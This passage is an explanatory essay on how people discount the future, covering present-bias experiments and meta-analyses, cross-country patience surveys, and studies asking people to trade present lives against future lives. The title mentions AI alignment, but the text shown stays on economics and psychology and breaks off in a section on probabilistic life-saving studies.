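# Do people value the long term? Present bias, concern for future generations, and what both mean for AI alignment

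## What "short-term", "long-term" and "beyond one's own lifetime" mean

Intertemporal choice is the study of decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as whether to save or spend, when to see a dentist, and how much of a forest to cut. Economists have written about it since the early nineteenth century, later joined by psychologists and philosophers. Much of the research concerns impatience, the readiness to take a smaller benefit now over a larger one later. Separate research examines how much people care about future generations, meaning people not yet born, most of whom will live after today's adults have died. Both use the language of discounting, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

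Suppose a town has to decide how much to fish its lake. One resident, a 40-year-old woman, wants a full net tonight because she has a bill to pay. She also wants income from fishing to supplement her pension in 25 years, which requires smaller catches from now on. And she would like people in the town to still be fishing the lake in 150 years, so she might accept a closure of the spawning grounds whose benefits would come only after her death. Her wish for tonight is short-term and her wish for retirement is long-term, but both concern her own life. Her hope for the town extends beyond her lifetime, to people she will never meet.

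Whether a future date falls within a person's lifetime depends on their age as well as the date. A 20-year-old can expect to be alive in fifty years but a 70-year-old cannot, so the same survey question about that time may concern one respondent's own old age and the world after another's death.

### One's own future and other people's

The resident may care about her own later life to a different degree than she cares about people who will live after she dies. She could neglect her pension and be devoted to the town's future, or the reverse. Shane Frederick's *Valuing future life and future lives* (2006), a paper on what researchers confuse when they discuss discounting, separates one's own future welfare from the welfare of others who will be alive later. It also distinguishes valuing a later outcome less because it will do less good when it comes from valuing the later good itself less.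 Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, shown here for the lake.

| | The later fish will do less good | The later good itself counts for less |
|---|---|---|
| Her own future | She expects a comfortable pension, so extra fish at 65 will help her less than fish today | The fish would help her just as much at 65, but 65 is far off and she cares less |
| Other people's future | She expects the townspeople of 150 years from now to be rich, or to have other food | They will need the fish as much as anyone does today, and she gives their need less weight |

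Most of the moral argument is about the right-hand column. Few people would object to the resident's planning around a good pension.

The rows of the table are less distinct than they look, because generations overlap. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, argues that any policy that discounts future welfare must therefore also disadvantage young people who are alive now. If welfare itself is discounted at 3% a year, a mother's lifetime welfare counts about 2.1 times as much as that of a daughter born 25 years later whose life goes equally well, even though both may be alive today.

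Questions about personal identity also blur the line between one's own future and other people's. Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), discusses philosophers who defend discounting one's own later welfare because identity over time is complex. If the resident will share few of her present memories and aims when she is 75, she may have reason to treat her later self somewhat as she would treat another person.

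Even so, different reasons apply to the two rows. The economist Thomas Schelling held in *Intergenerational discounting* (1995) that time preference concerns postponing one's own consumption and has little to do with cutting greenhouse gases, which moves income from some people to others. Likewise, people who pay for the spawning closure are not postponing a meal of their own until 2176. Preston Greene similarly argues in *Social bias, not time bias* (2024) that when people favour nearer generations, the likelier explanation is that they feel socially closer to them.

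That argument is about how best to interpret people's preferences, and predictions in this area have failed before. Philosophers had expected people to be biased towards the future (for example, to prefer that a pain already be over) only when the experiences were their own. Greene and colleagues (2021) tested this and did not find the expected difference between preferences for oneself and for others. This bias concerns past versus future rather than near versus distant, so the result does not refute the claim about social closeness. But it is a reason to test people's time preferences for themselves and for others before assuming a pattern.

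### The discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which someone values a later benefit less than the same benefit now. At a constant rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth, today, its size divided by (1 + r) multiplied by itself t times:

value now = benefit ÷ (1 + r)^t

This is compound interest run backwards. For a benefit of 100 units it gives the following values.

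| Yearly rate | Worth now if it comes in 25 years | In 100 years | In 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 37 | 22 |
| 3% | 48 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 30 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

For the resident's pension, a rate of 1% makes the later fish worth about 2.6 times as much as a rate of 5% does. That ratio rises to nearly 50 at 100 years and about 340 at 150 years. At 5%, which would seem ordinary in a savings decision, the town would refuse to give up one tonne of fish today to secure 1,000 tonnes for its residents in 150 years.

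Paul Samuelson introduced the formula to economics in a short article in 1937. Earlier writers had explained patience and impatience by a range of motives, such as self-restraint, the wish to leave a bequest, and the uncertainty of life. Samuelson's model replaced these with a single number. *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, a critical review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), recounts that he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave as the model describes, and that he disavowed any link between the model's "utility" and welfare. Economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple. Real choices often depart from a constant discount rate. The best-known departure is present bias, an extra weight on what happens immediately, which makes people abandon plans they made earlier.

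A discount rate also has to apply to something, such as goods or well-being. Frederick and his co-authors quote the philosopher John Broome, who thought that economists and philosophers often misunderstand each other about this, because economists usually discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers have well-being in mind. One can consistently discount goods without discounting well-being. For example, one fish today may be worth more than one fish in ten years, because a fish left in the lake can breed and become several. The resident can accept that exchange rate while caring exactly as much about the people who will eat in ten years as about those who eat tonight.

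### Four reasons to value a later benefit less

The most ordinary reason is risk. A disease may kill the fish, or the town may empty out, and then the sacrifice will have helped no one.

Expected wealth is another reason. An extra fish does more for a hungry person than for a well-fed one, so it will do less for later people if they are richer. Expected wealth can also be a reason to give later benefits more weight, if the people who receive them will be poorer than those who pay. In *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, Schelling (2000) observed that rich countries would bear the cost of limiting greenhouse gases for at least the first 50 years, while the benefits would go to countries that were then poor. On his account, the transfer runs from richer people to poorer ones, for whom each unit does more good.

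A person may also care less about a benefit because they feel socially distant from whoever receives it. Schelling suggested in 1995 that time may serve as a measure of distance, alongside geography, culture and kinship. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, calls one version of this "discounting for kinship" and considers whether partiality between generations could justify it. Social distance usually grows with time, but the resident may feel closer to her great-grandchild, born 60 years from now, than to a stranger alive today on another continent.

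The last of the four is pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, not because of risk, expected wealth or who receives it. It is the hardest to observe because a researcher has to hold everything else constant. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. They concluded that the usual experimental methods fail to isolate time preference. Most of the confounding factors raise the measured discount rate, and Frederick and colleagues suspected that with proper controls many choices would imply much lower rates, possibly zero.

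The answer to a single survey question can reflect all four. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991), in *Discounting Human Lives*, telephoned households in and around Maryland and Washington and asked them to choose between two government programmes of equal cost. In one version, Program A would save 100 people from dying of pollution now, and Program B would save 200 people 50 years from now. If we interpret the answer as a discount rate, choosing A implies a rate of at least 1.4% a year, the rate at which saving 200 lives in 50 years is worth the same as saving 100 today.

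A hypothetical respondent with ordinary beliefs might think there is an 80% chance that Program B will work as promised, which reduces its 200 lives to 160. She expects a richer society with better medicine to save a quarter of those people anyway, which leaves 120. She cares less about strangers in 50 years than about her neighbours and counts each stranger as four-fifths of a neighbour, which leaves 96. A pure time preference of 0.5% a year then lowers the figure to 75. She picks A, but she would have done so with no pure time preference at all, since 96 is already below Program A's 100. Another respondent might trust Program B completely, expect no medical progress and care about strangers as much as neighbours, but discount welfare itself at 1.5% a year. He values the 200 lives at 95, so he also picks A, and the interviewer records the same answer for both.

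The respondents' own explanations suggest that such mixing is common. Of the Maryland respondents who kept choosing to save present lives when the numbers changed, 47% told Cropper and colleagues that future lives would be saved some other way. People can make that forecast about technology and still care fully about future people. Others cited uncertainty about the future.

### Wants, considered preferences, values and welfare

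Discounting describes how a person weighs benefits by date, but not which of the person's attitudes the weights should come from. The resident's urge to fill the net tonight is a momentary want. John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of intertemporal choice in 1834, thought that the presence of a desired object "seems to rouse all the faculties" and fix them on it. Her considered preference is what she would choose if she had the facts and time to think, perhaps a catch limit that she would vote for in the winter even if she would resent it in June. Her values are her more general standards for what matters, such as the belief that a town should not use up what it did not make. Her welfare is how well her own life goes.

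Welfare economics tends to treat these as the same. *Valuing the future* (2003), a review of work on social discounting, describes the whole field as built around treating "X prefers A to B" and "X has higher welfare in A" as the same statement. But if the resident votes for the spawning closure knowing that it will reduce her income and help only people born after her death, she prefers an outcome in which she is worse off. A vote count would record her preference correctly, but an economist who read it as evidence of her own welfare would wrongly conclude that the closure makes her better off.

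An impatient choice may reflect a person's considered preference rather than a lapse from it. According to Frederick and his co-authors, people who depart from the standard model of discounting do not generally regard their choices as errors, and are not necessarily breaking any rule they think they should follow.

Sustainability means using resources so that later people can live at least as well as present people do. A discount rate determines how much a loss to later residents counts, and a high enough rate can make a plan that empties the lake in 80 years acceptable. Sustainability rules the plan out unless the town leaves something that makes up for the fish, such as another industry. Talbot Page, in *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, draws a related contrast between two views of energy policy. On the first, society should discount the long-term costs of nuclear waste or oil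 depletion like any other future cost. The second treats justice between generations as a matter of opportunity, and Page finds it closer to commonsense ideas of justice among people who live at the same time.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Researchers learn how much people value the future from what people say they would choose (stated preferences) and from what their actual choices imply (revealed preferences). Each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

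People's stated preferences depend on how the question is worded. In a study reported in the 2002 review, Frederick and Read asked people what amount in 30 years would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of about 17% a year. When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, or about 2% a year. Wording also affects answers about later generations. Frederick found in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003) that different ways of asking evoke or suppress different considerations, which dramatically changes the implied weight on future lives.

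Revealed preferences come from choices with real consequences, but those choices may reflect people's circumstances more than their preferences. If the resident leaves a fish in the lake tonight, her neighbour may catch it tomorrow, so she has little reason to leave it, however patient she is and however much she cares about the town in 150 years. An observer who inferred the residents' discount rate from an emptied lake would mistake the effect of having no catch limit for impatience. Carson and Roth Tran (2009) make the general point that common property can lead to behaviour that looks like extreme discounting and that effective policy can address.

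Stated preferences can cover any horizon, including the lives of people centuries from now, but respondents give up nothing by answering. Revealed preferences come from choices that require people to give something up, but these choices are limited to what people can buy, save, vote on or leave behind, and they rarely show which of the four reasons people had.

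## Experiments on impatience within a person's own life

In Samuelson's formula the discount rate is the same for every year, so a person who follows it never changes her plans merely because time has passed. If she prefers 110 fish in 31 days to 100 fish in 30 days, she will still prefer the 110 fish on the thirtieth day, when she could have the 100 immediately. Since the early 1980s, psychologists and economists have run experiments in which many people change their minds. They have proposed formulas to describe the change and tried to measure its size, but they still disagree about whether choices involving money can reveal it.

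### Formulas in which impatience fades with delay

Psychologists often use a hyperbola with a single parameter:

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, and V is what it is worth to the person now. Impatience, measured by k, varies from person to person. Someone with k = 0.15 per day values 110 units tomorrow at 110 ÷ 1.15, or about 96, so she takes 100 today. A month in advance, she values 100 units in 30 days at 100 ÷ 5.5, or 18.2, and 110 units in 31 days at 110 ÷ 5.65, or 19.5, so she plans to wait. The extra day lowers a reward's value much more when she could have the reward today than when she must wait 30 days anyway.

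Economists more often use the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ model. It keeps a constant discount rate and adds a single drop in value between the present and everything later. If x0 is what a person gets now, xt is what she gets t periods later, and u is the enjoyment each brings, the whole sequence is worth

U = u(x0) + β Σ δ^t u(xt), summed over all later periods

The discount factor δ corresponds to 1 ÷ (1 + r) in the earlier formula, and β measures present bias. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and a smaller β means a stronger bias.

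Suppose that β = 0.75 and δ = 1, so the person discounts only through present bias. She compares 100 units of enjoyment today with 110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 110 are worth 0.75 × 110 = 82.5 to her, so she takes the 100. A month earlier, both options lay in the future, so β reduced their values to 75 and 82.5, and she planned to wait for the 110. She abandons that plan on the day, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

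With β = 0.938, tomorrow's 110 are now worth about 103 to her, so she waits as planned. She would abandon the plan only if β were below 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91. More generally, someone with β = 0.938 takes the immediate payment only if waiting would add less than about 7%, while someone with β = 0.75 takes it even if waiting would add 30%.

### The size of present bias

The estimates of 0.938 for money and 0.75 for other rewards come from *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025), which pools 86 studies. An earlier working paper, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), drew on 62 papers and found a larger bias for both money and other rewards. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) analysed 220 estimates from 28 articles that all used one method, in which people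 divide a budget between an earlier and a later date at several exchange rates.

| Meta-analysis | β for money (95% interval) | β for other rewards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues (2021) | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.90); 0.87 (0.82 to 0.92) after correction for selective reporting | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.85) |
| Cheung and colleagues (2025) | 0.938 (0.905 to 0.972) after correction for selective reporting | 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) |
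| Imai and colleagues | 0.976 or 0.994, depending on the statistical model | 0.880 or 0.907, for effort only |

For rewards other than money, every value in the 2025 interval is low enough to produce the reversal in the worked example, but for money only the very lowest values are.

Selective reporting matters here because researchers expect to find present bias and may leave a result unpublished when they do not. Without selective reporting, small, imprecise studies should overestimate and underestimate the true value equally often. In the 2021 data for money, Cheung and colleagues found too few high estimates among the imprecise ones, which suggests that some had gone unreported. They corrected for this by removing the surplus of low estimates, recalculating the average, and filling in the results that seemed to be missing. They found no such gap for other rewards, though they had only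 13 estimates.

The meta-analyses disagree about money partly because they cover different methods. When Cheung and colleagues looked only at studies in which people divided a budget, their average β for money was 0.98, close to that of Imai and colleagues. There is less evidence on effort, for which Imai and colleagues had 24 estimates from nine studies. One of their corrections for selective reporting moved β for effort to 0.993, which would leave almost no bias, but two others put it at 0.90 and 0.93.

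Individual estimates also vary considerably around the average. Of the estimates for money in the 2021 dataset, 57% showed significant present bias, 36% showed no significant bias and 7% showed a bias towards the future. Studies of the general adult population found stronger present bias than studies of university students. Cheung and colleagues suspect that laboratories attract unusually self-controlled people, since participants have to sign up and then arrive at the right place and time. They found no significant difference between studies with real stakes and studies with hypothetical ones.

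### Choices about money and choices about work

Economists have a theoretical reason to doubt that experiments with money measure impatience. Suppose a woman can borrow from a bank at 5% a year, and an experimenter offers her $100 today or $110 in a year. However much she wants to spend today, she should choose the $110, borrow $100 now, and repay $105 when the $110 arrives. Her choice then shows only that her bank charges less than 10%, not how impatient she is. Participants who doubt that the experimenter will pay in a year also have good reason to take the money now, even if they are patient.

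Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided both problems by asking people to choose when to do dull work. They recruited 102 students at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. One job was to copy rows of blurry, randomly ordered Greek letters, and the other was to clear four rows in a game of Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Students who finished everything received $100 in the seventh week and those who did not received $10, so they could not earn more by changing when they worked. They also could not save up tasks or borrow them from anyone.

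In week 1 each student used sliders to divide tasks between week 2 and week 3. The exchange rate varied by question, so each task done in week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3. In week 2, with part of the work due that day, the students answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers. A computer then picked one answer at random, and the student had to carry it out. It picked from the week 2 answers nine times in ten and from the week 1 answers otherwise, so students had a reason to take both rounds seriously. Before each round they did ten tasks of each job, which reminded them how tedious the work was.

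Augenblick and colleagues analysed the choices of 80 students. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When that date arrived, they assigned it 24.1, about 9% fewer, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. Most of them also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received any immediate payment in cash. For money, β was 0.97. When the researchers used only the three-week delays, it was 0.99, statistically indistinguishable from no bias.

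The students had about eight hours left on average when they made their second round of choices, so running out of time on the day does not explain the change. The change also does not look like random error, because a student who cut back when the work came due in the first three weeks was 58% more likely than others to do so again in the next three. An unexpectedly hard task could also lead someone to revise a plan, but the researchers estimated separately how burdensome the students found the work in each week, and changes in that burden did not seem to explain the pattern.

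The design may understate present bias. Each answer had less than a 10% chance of being carried out, so a student who put work off could not be sure of avoiding it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days ahead and once when the work was about to begin. It found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain.

The objection about borrowing explains why β might be closer to 1 for money, but people don't behave quite as it predicts. The Berkeley students' choices about money implied a discount rate of between 40% and 140% a year, far above ordinary bank rates. Augenblick and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Coller and Williams explained the borrowing argument to participants and told them market interest rates, with only a small effect. Many people apparently don't treat an experimental payment like money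 in the bank. Money experiments therefore probably detect some present bias, but less than they would if people usually spent a payment as soon as they received it.

It is less clear whether present bias is a single trait. Among the Berkeley students, the estimates of β for work and for money were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so a student's choices about money barely predicted their choices about the Greek-letter task. But in a 2020 study of Chinese teenagers, Cheung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between present bias for money and for food. Until more studies measure several kinds of reward in the same people, a test with money is a poor basis for predicting how someone will treat a forest or a fishery.

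### Wanting to be bound

A person who expects to abandon her plans has a reason to restrict her own later choices. Economists call such a restriction a commitment device. Examples include a savings account that does not allow early withdrawals and a catch limit that the fishing town votes for in winter and has to obey in June. Demand for commitment devices would show that people do not fully endorse their own impatience.

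In week 4 of the Berkeley experiment, Augenblick and colleagues offered the students a device of this kind. Each student could choose to have the answers given a week in advance count with a probability of 90% instead of 10%. To measure how much the students wanted this, the researchers asked the question 15 times, with different sums of up to $10 attached to one option or the other.

When commitment was free, 47 of the 80 students (59%) chose it. Only 9% did when it meant giving up 25 cents, and 90% did when it earned them 25 cents.

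Those numbers are close to what indifference would produce. If all 80 students had decided on the free offer by coin toss, 47 or more would have committed about 7% of the time. Indifference would also explain why 25 cents swayed nearly everyone.

The students' earlier behaviour gives some evidence that the choice to commit was more than noise, though the link depends on how one measures present bias. In week 2, those who later chose commitment cut an average of 3.6 tasks from the day's work, while the others cut 0.9. The estimated β was 0.84 for the first group and 0.97 for the second, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But when the researchers used the first three weeks to classify students as present-biased or not, the classification did not predict who would commit.

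The low price is weaker evidence than it seems, because little was at stake. Three or four tasks take about three minutes, and a student who skipped them in week 2 mostly had to do them in week 3 anyway. Few people would pay even 25 cents to prevent that. Larger stakes provide a better test. Augenblick and colleagues cite a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin of a savings account in the Philippines that restricted holders' access to their money. Women who showed present bias in hypothetical choices were more likely to open an account, but the study found no such link for men.

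People may also fail to use commitment devices because they do not foresee needing them. The economist Matthew Gibson tested how people respond to information about their own past choices. His results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism, which would help explain why few people use commitment devices. If so, weak demand for these devices does not show that people approve of their impatience, because people who expect to keep their plans see no reason to seek help.

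### Patience around the world

Most of this research comes from a few rich countries. Two large surveys have measured patience much more widely, but they used hypothetical questions.

For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Interviewers offered a series of choices between a sum today and a larger sum in 12 months, such as 100 euros against 107.50, and used each answer to set the next choice. The researchers scaled the sums to each country's median household income. Respondents also rated their willingness to wait. The researchers chose these questions from a longer list because they best predicted choices in experiments with real payments. They gave the series of choices about 70% of the weight in the final score.

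Many of the most patient populations were in Europe or the English-speaking world, but patience varied more within countries than between them. In almost every country, more patient people were more likely to save and had more education. Richer countries were also more patient on average, but this correlation cannot show whether patience makes countries rich or whether living comfortably makes it easier to wait.

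Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, looked more closely at circumstances, surveying 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans, for example, chose between $500 now and $550 in 12 months. The later sum then rose to $600 and $750 for those who took the $500, and fell to $510 and $505 for those who chose to wait. Further questions tested for inconsistencies. The study counted respondents as present-biased if they preferred $500 now to $550 in 12 months, but $550 in two years to $500 in 12 months.

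Ruggeri and colleagues found both discounting and present bias in every country, with larger differences between individuals than between countries. People discounted more where inequality and inflation were higher. Lower-income groups were not significantly more likely than others to make inconsistent choices, so the researchers rejected the idea that poor people are extreme decision-makers by nature.

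The result for inflation shows how easily prudence can look like impatience in a survey. If prices rise by 50% in a year, 550 units of the local currency will buy only what 367 buy today, so even a perfectly patient person would do better to take 500 now. The same applies to a respondent who doubts that anyone will pay her in a year. The inconsistencies are harder to explain away, but Ruggeri and colleagues asked about both pairs of dates in a single sitting. They did not return a year later to see whether respondents abandoned their plans, whereas Augenblick and colleagues checked after a week. The survey evidence for worldwide impatience is therefore stronger than the evidence for worldwide present bias.

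### Efficient appliances

Impatience about one's own future could affect the environment through purchases of efficient appliances. Suppose an efficient refrigerator costs $100 more than an ordinary one and saves $13 a year in electricity for ten years, or $130 in all. A shopper with β = 0.75 and no other discounting values the savings at $97.50 and buys the ordinary model, even if she had planned the week before to buy the efficient one. But she is exchanging money for money, so the estimate for money, β = 0.938, is arguably the right one to use. At that value, the savings are worth about $122 to her, and she buys the efficient refrigerator.

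Ordinary interest makes a larger difference. A shopper who owes money on a credit card at 20% a year should value the ten years of savings at only about $55, so she would do better to put the extra $100 toward her debt, no matter how patient she is or how much she cares about the climate. A landlord whose tenants pay the electricity bill has even less reason to spend the extra money.

For this reason, a purchase is weak evidence of a person's impatience. Economists have estimated discount rates from purchases of durable goods since at least 1979, when Jerry Hausman published a study of air conditioners. They assume that impatience explains the purchase and calculate how much would be needed, so their estimates cannot show that impatience is the cause. To test that, a researcher has to measure patience separately and compare it with what people buy. Falk and colleagues did this for saving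 and education. Their results make a link between patience and buying efficient appliances plausible, but their questions measured something closer to saving for oneself than to a purchase that depends on electricity prices, credit and who pays the bill.

### From weeks to centuries

The experiments cover short delays. In the studies that Imai and colleagues collected, the typical delay was about a month and the longest was 20 years, so small errors in the estimates can grow large when extended to a century. For choices about work, Augenblick and colleagues estimated a daily discount factor δ of 1.000, with a standard error of 0.004. A factor of 1.000 means no discounting apart from present bias, but a factor of 0.996, one standard error lower, would cut the value of a benefit a year away by about three-quarters. The researchers had little confidence in extending the estimate beyond the seven-day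 delay they used.

Their estimated discount rates for money would give absurd results over long periods. At 40% a year, the lowest rate in their range, one tonne of fish today would be worth more than the Earth's weight in fish 150 years from now. Nobody who took cash in the laboratory was endorsing that trade.

The choice of formula also matters. Under both a hyperbola with k = 0.03 per year and a constant discount rate of 3%, 100 units received in one year are worth about 97 now, and researchers could not tell the two formulas apart in an experiment lasting a few weeks. If the 100 units arrive in 150 years, they are worth 18 now under the hyperbola and 1.2 under the constant rate.

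Present bias alone has a limited effect on how people value the distant future, because β lowers the value of every later date by the same proportion. Someone with β = 0.75 and no other discounting gives a benefit tomorrow or in 150 years three-quarters of the weight of the same benefit today. If the fishing town votes this winter on closing the spawning grounds from next spring, the losses and benefits both lie in the future, so β doesn't affect the comparison. Present bias could lead residents to vote to reopen the grounds in the spring, when the closure starts to reduce their catch.

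In all of these experiments, the person who waits is also the person who receives the reward, so even exact measurements over long delays would not show how much weight people give to others who will live after them.

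## Surveys that ask people to trade present lives against future lives

Researchers have asked people to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later, to learn how much weight respondents give to those who will live after them. The question arose from environmental regulation, which often prevents cancers that would otherwise kill people decades after exposure. Cropper, Aydede and Portney described a "heated dispute" between the US Office of Management and Budget and the Environmental Protection Agency over whether such lives should count for less. The three economists polled people by telephone in Maryland and Washington, then put the question to a national sample.

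### From six lives to forty-five

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, combined the answers of about 3,000 households. Interviewers asked people to choose between a government programme that would save 100 people from pollution now and one that would save people later. The delay was 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 years, and the number of people saved later also varied.

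The researchers used these choices to estimate how many later lives the median respondent considered equal to one life today. If that number is 6 for lives 25 years from now, then 6 = (1 + r)^25, which gives a yearly discount rate r of 7.4%.

| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 18% |
| 10 years | 3 | 12% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.9% |
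| 100 years | 45 | 3.9% |

The rate fell because the number of lives people required rose more slowly than a constant rate would predict. The number still rose, so the falling rate does not mean that people cared more about the distant future than the near future. At a constant 7.4% a year, the required number would have multiplied by six every 25 years and reached 1,296 at 100 years, but the median respondent asked for 45. Between year 25 and year 100, it grew by only 2.7% a year.

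The value respondents placed on saving a life fell fastest over the first five years of delay. A life saved in five years counted for less than half as much as a life saved today, but over the next five years its value fell by only about 5% a year. Respondents seem to have discounted lives heavily for not being saved now, and much less for each further decade of delay. Different people answered at each delay, so the table cannot show whether any one person reasons this way, but the pattern resembles the hyperbola that fits choices about money.

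The medians also don't show how deeply respondents disagreed. At a delay of 100 years, 47% preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 later. If another 3% had done the same, the median would have been at least 70 lives instead of 45. But at every delay shown in the published graphs, about 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people. Some of them mentioned a responsibility towards future generations.

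People paid attention to the numbers. Groups offered a better exchange rate chose the future programme more often, and groups given a longer delay chose it less often. But the reasons people gave had little to do with the worth of a later life. In the Washington poll, 31% of those who always chose the present said technology would save future people anyway, and 15% said the future was uncertain. Another 32% said people should live day by day, which comes closest to pure time preference. Cropper and colleagues conceded that people who counted on technology might not have been answering the intended question.

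Self-interest could also have influenced the answers, particularly at 5 or 10 years, when most respondents would still be alive. In the national survey, the 40% who said they had considered the effects on themselves or their families were no more likely than the others to choose the present programme.

### Seven ways of asking

Frederick tested how much of this result depended on the way the question was asked. His 2003 survey of 401 people used seven question formats to ask about present and future lives. A later paper on survey methods, *How to measure time preferences*, lists them as choice, matching, rating, "total", sequence, "equity" and "context". The choice format resembles the pollution question. In the matching format, respondents themselves state how many lives saved later would be as good as a given number saved now.

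Matching questions produced lower discount rates than choice questions, and in many of the formats respondents showed no preference for the living. Frederick noted that the format can affect which considerations respondents have in mind, including uncertainty. People choosing between two government programmes a century apart may think that the later one could fail or that nobody will need it. Those thinking only about whether one death is as bad as another have less reason to favour the present.

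He also suspected that the choice format gives respondents a hint. Asking them to choose between 100 lives now and 200 later implies that a later life might reasonably count for half as much, "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". Someone who has never thought about the matter may conclude that it is sensible to discount somewhat, and then try to work out how much. With matching, the researcher suggests no exchange rate.

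Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues tested the difference using money in *How to measure discount rates?*, an earlier version of the paper on survey methods. They asked people to compare a $300 rebate from their city now with a larger one in 1, 10 or 50 years, and analysed the answers of the 316 who passed an attention check. Under the hyperbolic formula, the median respondent in the matching group valued $300 in a year at about $172 today. In the two groups that made choices, the figures were about $116 and $85. The amounts offered and their order also affected people's answers.

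This supports Frederick's suspicion about choice questions, but it does not show that matching is neutral. Participants found choices easier to understand, and Hardisty and colleagues found that choices better predicted real behaviour such as smoking. Matching may also have its own bias, because a confused respondent can copy the number already on the page, which the researcher will record as a discount rate of zero.

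### Generations instead of dates

In one of Frederick's questions, which gave no dates, respondents chose between saving 300 lives in their own generation and saving 100 in each of three generations (their own, their children's and their grandchildren's). Eighty percent chose the equal split. This result rules out a simple wish to save lives as early as possible, but it doesn't show that people value all lives equally. A respondent could value a life in her own generation somewhat more and still think it unfair to save lives in only one generation.

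In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) put a version of this question to nearly 10,000 British adults. Interviewers from a national survey questioned them face to face between 2013 and 2015. Each respondent saw a card with three policies that would start next year, run for 30 years and cost the same. About half the respondents chose between health policies that would save lives, and the rest chose between policies that would prevent disastrous floods.

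In the table below, the three numbers after each policy are its benefits to the respondent's own, children's and grandchildren's generations, in millions of lives or hundreds of floods. The researchers worried that people would choose the equal-shares option only because it looked fair, so they replaced that option in a second version.

| Question | Policy A (3, 2, 1) | Policy B (0, 3, 3) | Policy C | No preference |
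|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, with C as 2, 2, 2 | 13% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| Lives, with C as 1, 2, 3 | 23% | 22% | 51% | 5% |
| Floods, with C as 2, 2, 2 | 29% | 26% | 40% | 6% |
| Floods, with C as 1, 2, 3 | 32% | 21% | 40% | 8% |

All the policies provide six units of benefit in total, so anyone who discounts later lives at any positive rate, and cares about nothing else, should choose A. At the 3.5% rate that Graham and colleagues took from standard British practice, A is worth 30% more than equal shares. Yet the share of respondents who chose A never exceeded a third.

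The second version allows a cleaner comparison, because A and C contain the same numbers in reverse order. For lives, more than twice as many people chose the policy that favoured their grandchildren's generation as chose the reverse. For floods, the margin was only 40% to 32%. That card offered three policies, two of which favoured later generations, and people choosing at random would have picked A about a third of the time. The flood result is therefore much weaker evidence of concern for the future than the result for lives.

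Policy C's popularity also calls for some caution, since some people in each sample may have chosen it because it was the least extreme policy on the card. Its share barely differed between the two versions, which went to different samples, even though the second gave the grandchildren's generation three times as much as the respondent's own.

Replacing dates with generations also changes who the beneficiaries are. "Your grandchildren's generation" includes many people who are already alive, and the phrase prompts respondents to think of their own families. Graham and colleagues acknowledged that people probably felt close to these generations. Family ties cannot be the whole explanation, since 73% of respondents who had never been responsible for a child declined Policy A even in the second version of the question about lives.

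The new wording also appears to have reversed the effect of having children. In the American surveys, parents with children at home discounted lives saved 25 or more years away more heavily than other people did. Cropper and colleagues suggested that parents want to protect their children while they are young, and in 25 years they will be adults. In Britain, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than others to choose the policy that saved the most lives in their own generation. Parents may picture strangers when they read "25 years from now", but "your children's generation" includes their own children at any age.

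### Doubt about whether help will arrive

In both surveys, respondents were told how many lives each programme would save and had to decide for themselves whether to believe it. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law and three co-authors, 2024) gave participants explicit odds in six studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first study, participants chose between certainly saving one person now and possibly saving ten people in 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years. The chance of saving the ten rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

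Someone who counted every life equally and cared only about the expected number saved would choose the future group once the chance of saving them passed 10%, because a 10% chance of saving ten lives saves one life on average. More participants chose the future group as that chance rose, but they needed better odds to choose people further away in time.

That preference does not necessarily reflect a lack of concern for future people, because many people prefer a sure thing to a gamble even when both benefit themselves. The next two studies removed the sure thing by giving one side a fixed 50% chance and varying the other. Participants did the task in both directions. The table below shows the results for a delay of 100 years. Its last column, calculated here from the averages, gives the weight each future life would need for the two options to have equal expected value.

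| Fixed option, with a 50% chance | Other option | Chance at which the average participant found them equal | Implied weight of one future life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life now | One life in 100 years | 58.4% | 0.86 |
| One life in 100 years | One life now | 36.5% | 0.73 |
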